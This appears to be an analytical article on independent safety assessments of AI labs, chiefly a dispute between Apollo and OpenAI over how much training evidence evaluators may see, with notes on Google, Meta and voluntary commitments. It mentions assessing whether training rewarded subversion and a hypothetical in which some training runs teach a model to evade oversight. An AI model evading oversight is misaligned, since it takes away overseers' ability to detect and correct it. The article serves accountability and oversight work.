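Google recently ran a pilot of outside testing that used secure enclaves. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute examined only a Gemini model's answers, so neither could find out whether Google's monitors cover its internal agents.

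Meta hasn't signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it hasn't promised evaluators even the access that signatories promise. Brundage and colleagues found in 2025 that participation in outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. A lab that gives evaluators no access also avoids headlines about how narrow its access is, which puts the labs that do give access at an unfair disadvantage.

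### Access that a lab can narrow

By early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

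If Meinke is right, Apollo could learn something about the claim that training didn't reward subversion, but only for that part of that model's training. It would have little evidence about the other three claims. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Suppose a lab had done 20 training runs and two had taught a model to evade oversight. An assessor who saw one run chosen at random would have a 10 per cent chance of seeing one of those two, and a lab that chose the run could make that chance zero.

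There may be a less troubling explanation. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages and had so far specified the evidence only for the first. This was a pilot, and OpenAI's staff have limited time to prepare records. But six evaluators can't plan four months of work if they don't know whether they will see the evidence for the second stage.

People outside the company know about this dispute because Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss its terms. Under the contract excerpts from 2025, OpenAI could have treated those terms as confidential, and the public might have mistaken a narrower assessment for a complete one. But Apollo can do little besides publicize the dispute. It can't require OpenAI to give it access to a training run, and no regulator can settle the disagreement. Apollo could withdraw in protest, but then nobody would be doing the assessment.

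Evaluators also have reason to soften their complaints. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details with OpenAI, so it will be negotiating access for that assessment while writing its first report. Its promise to list every refusal helps, because leaving one out would break a public commitment. A researcher with approved access under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is in a stronger position, since only the regulator can end that access, and only after hearing from the researcher.

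OpenAI says the pilots fulfill commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors when nobody forced it to. Both points are fair, and together they show the problem with voluntary access, since the company that made the promise also decides whether it has kept it.

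Even a full assessment would lose value as the lab's models changed. By the time Apollo finishes its four months, OpenAI's customers may be running their agents on a model Apollo never examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply.
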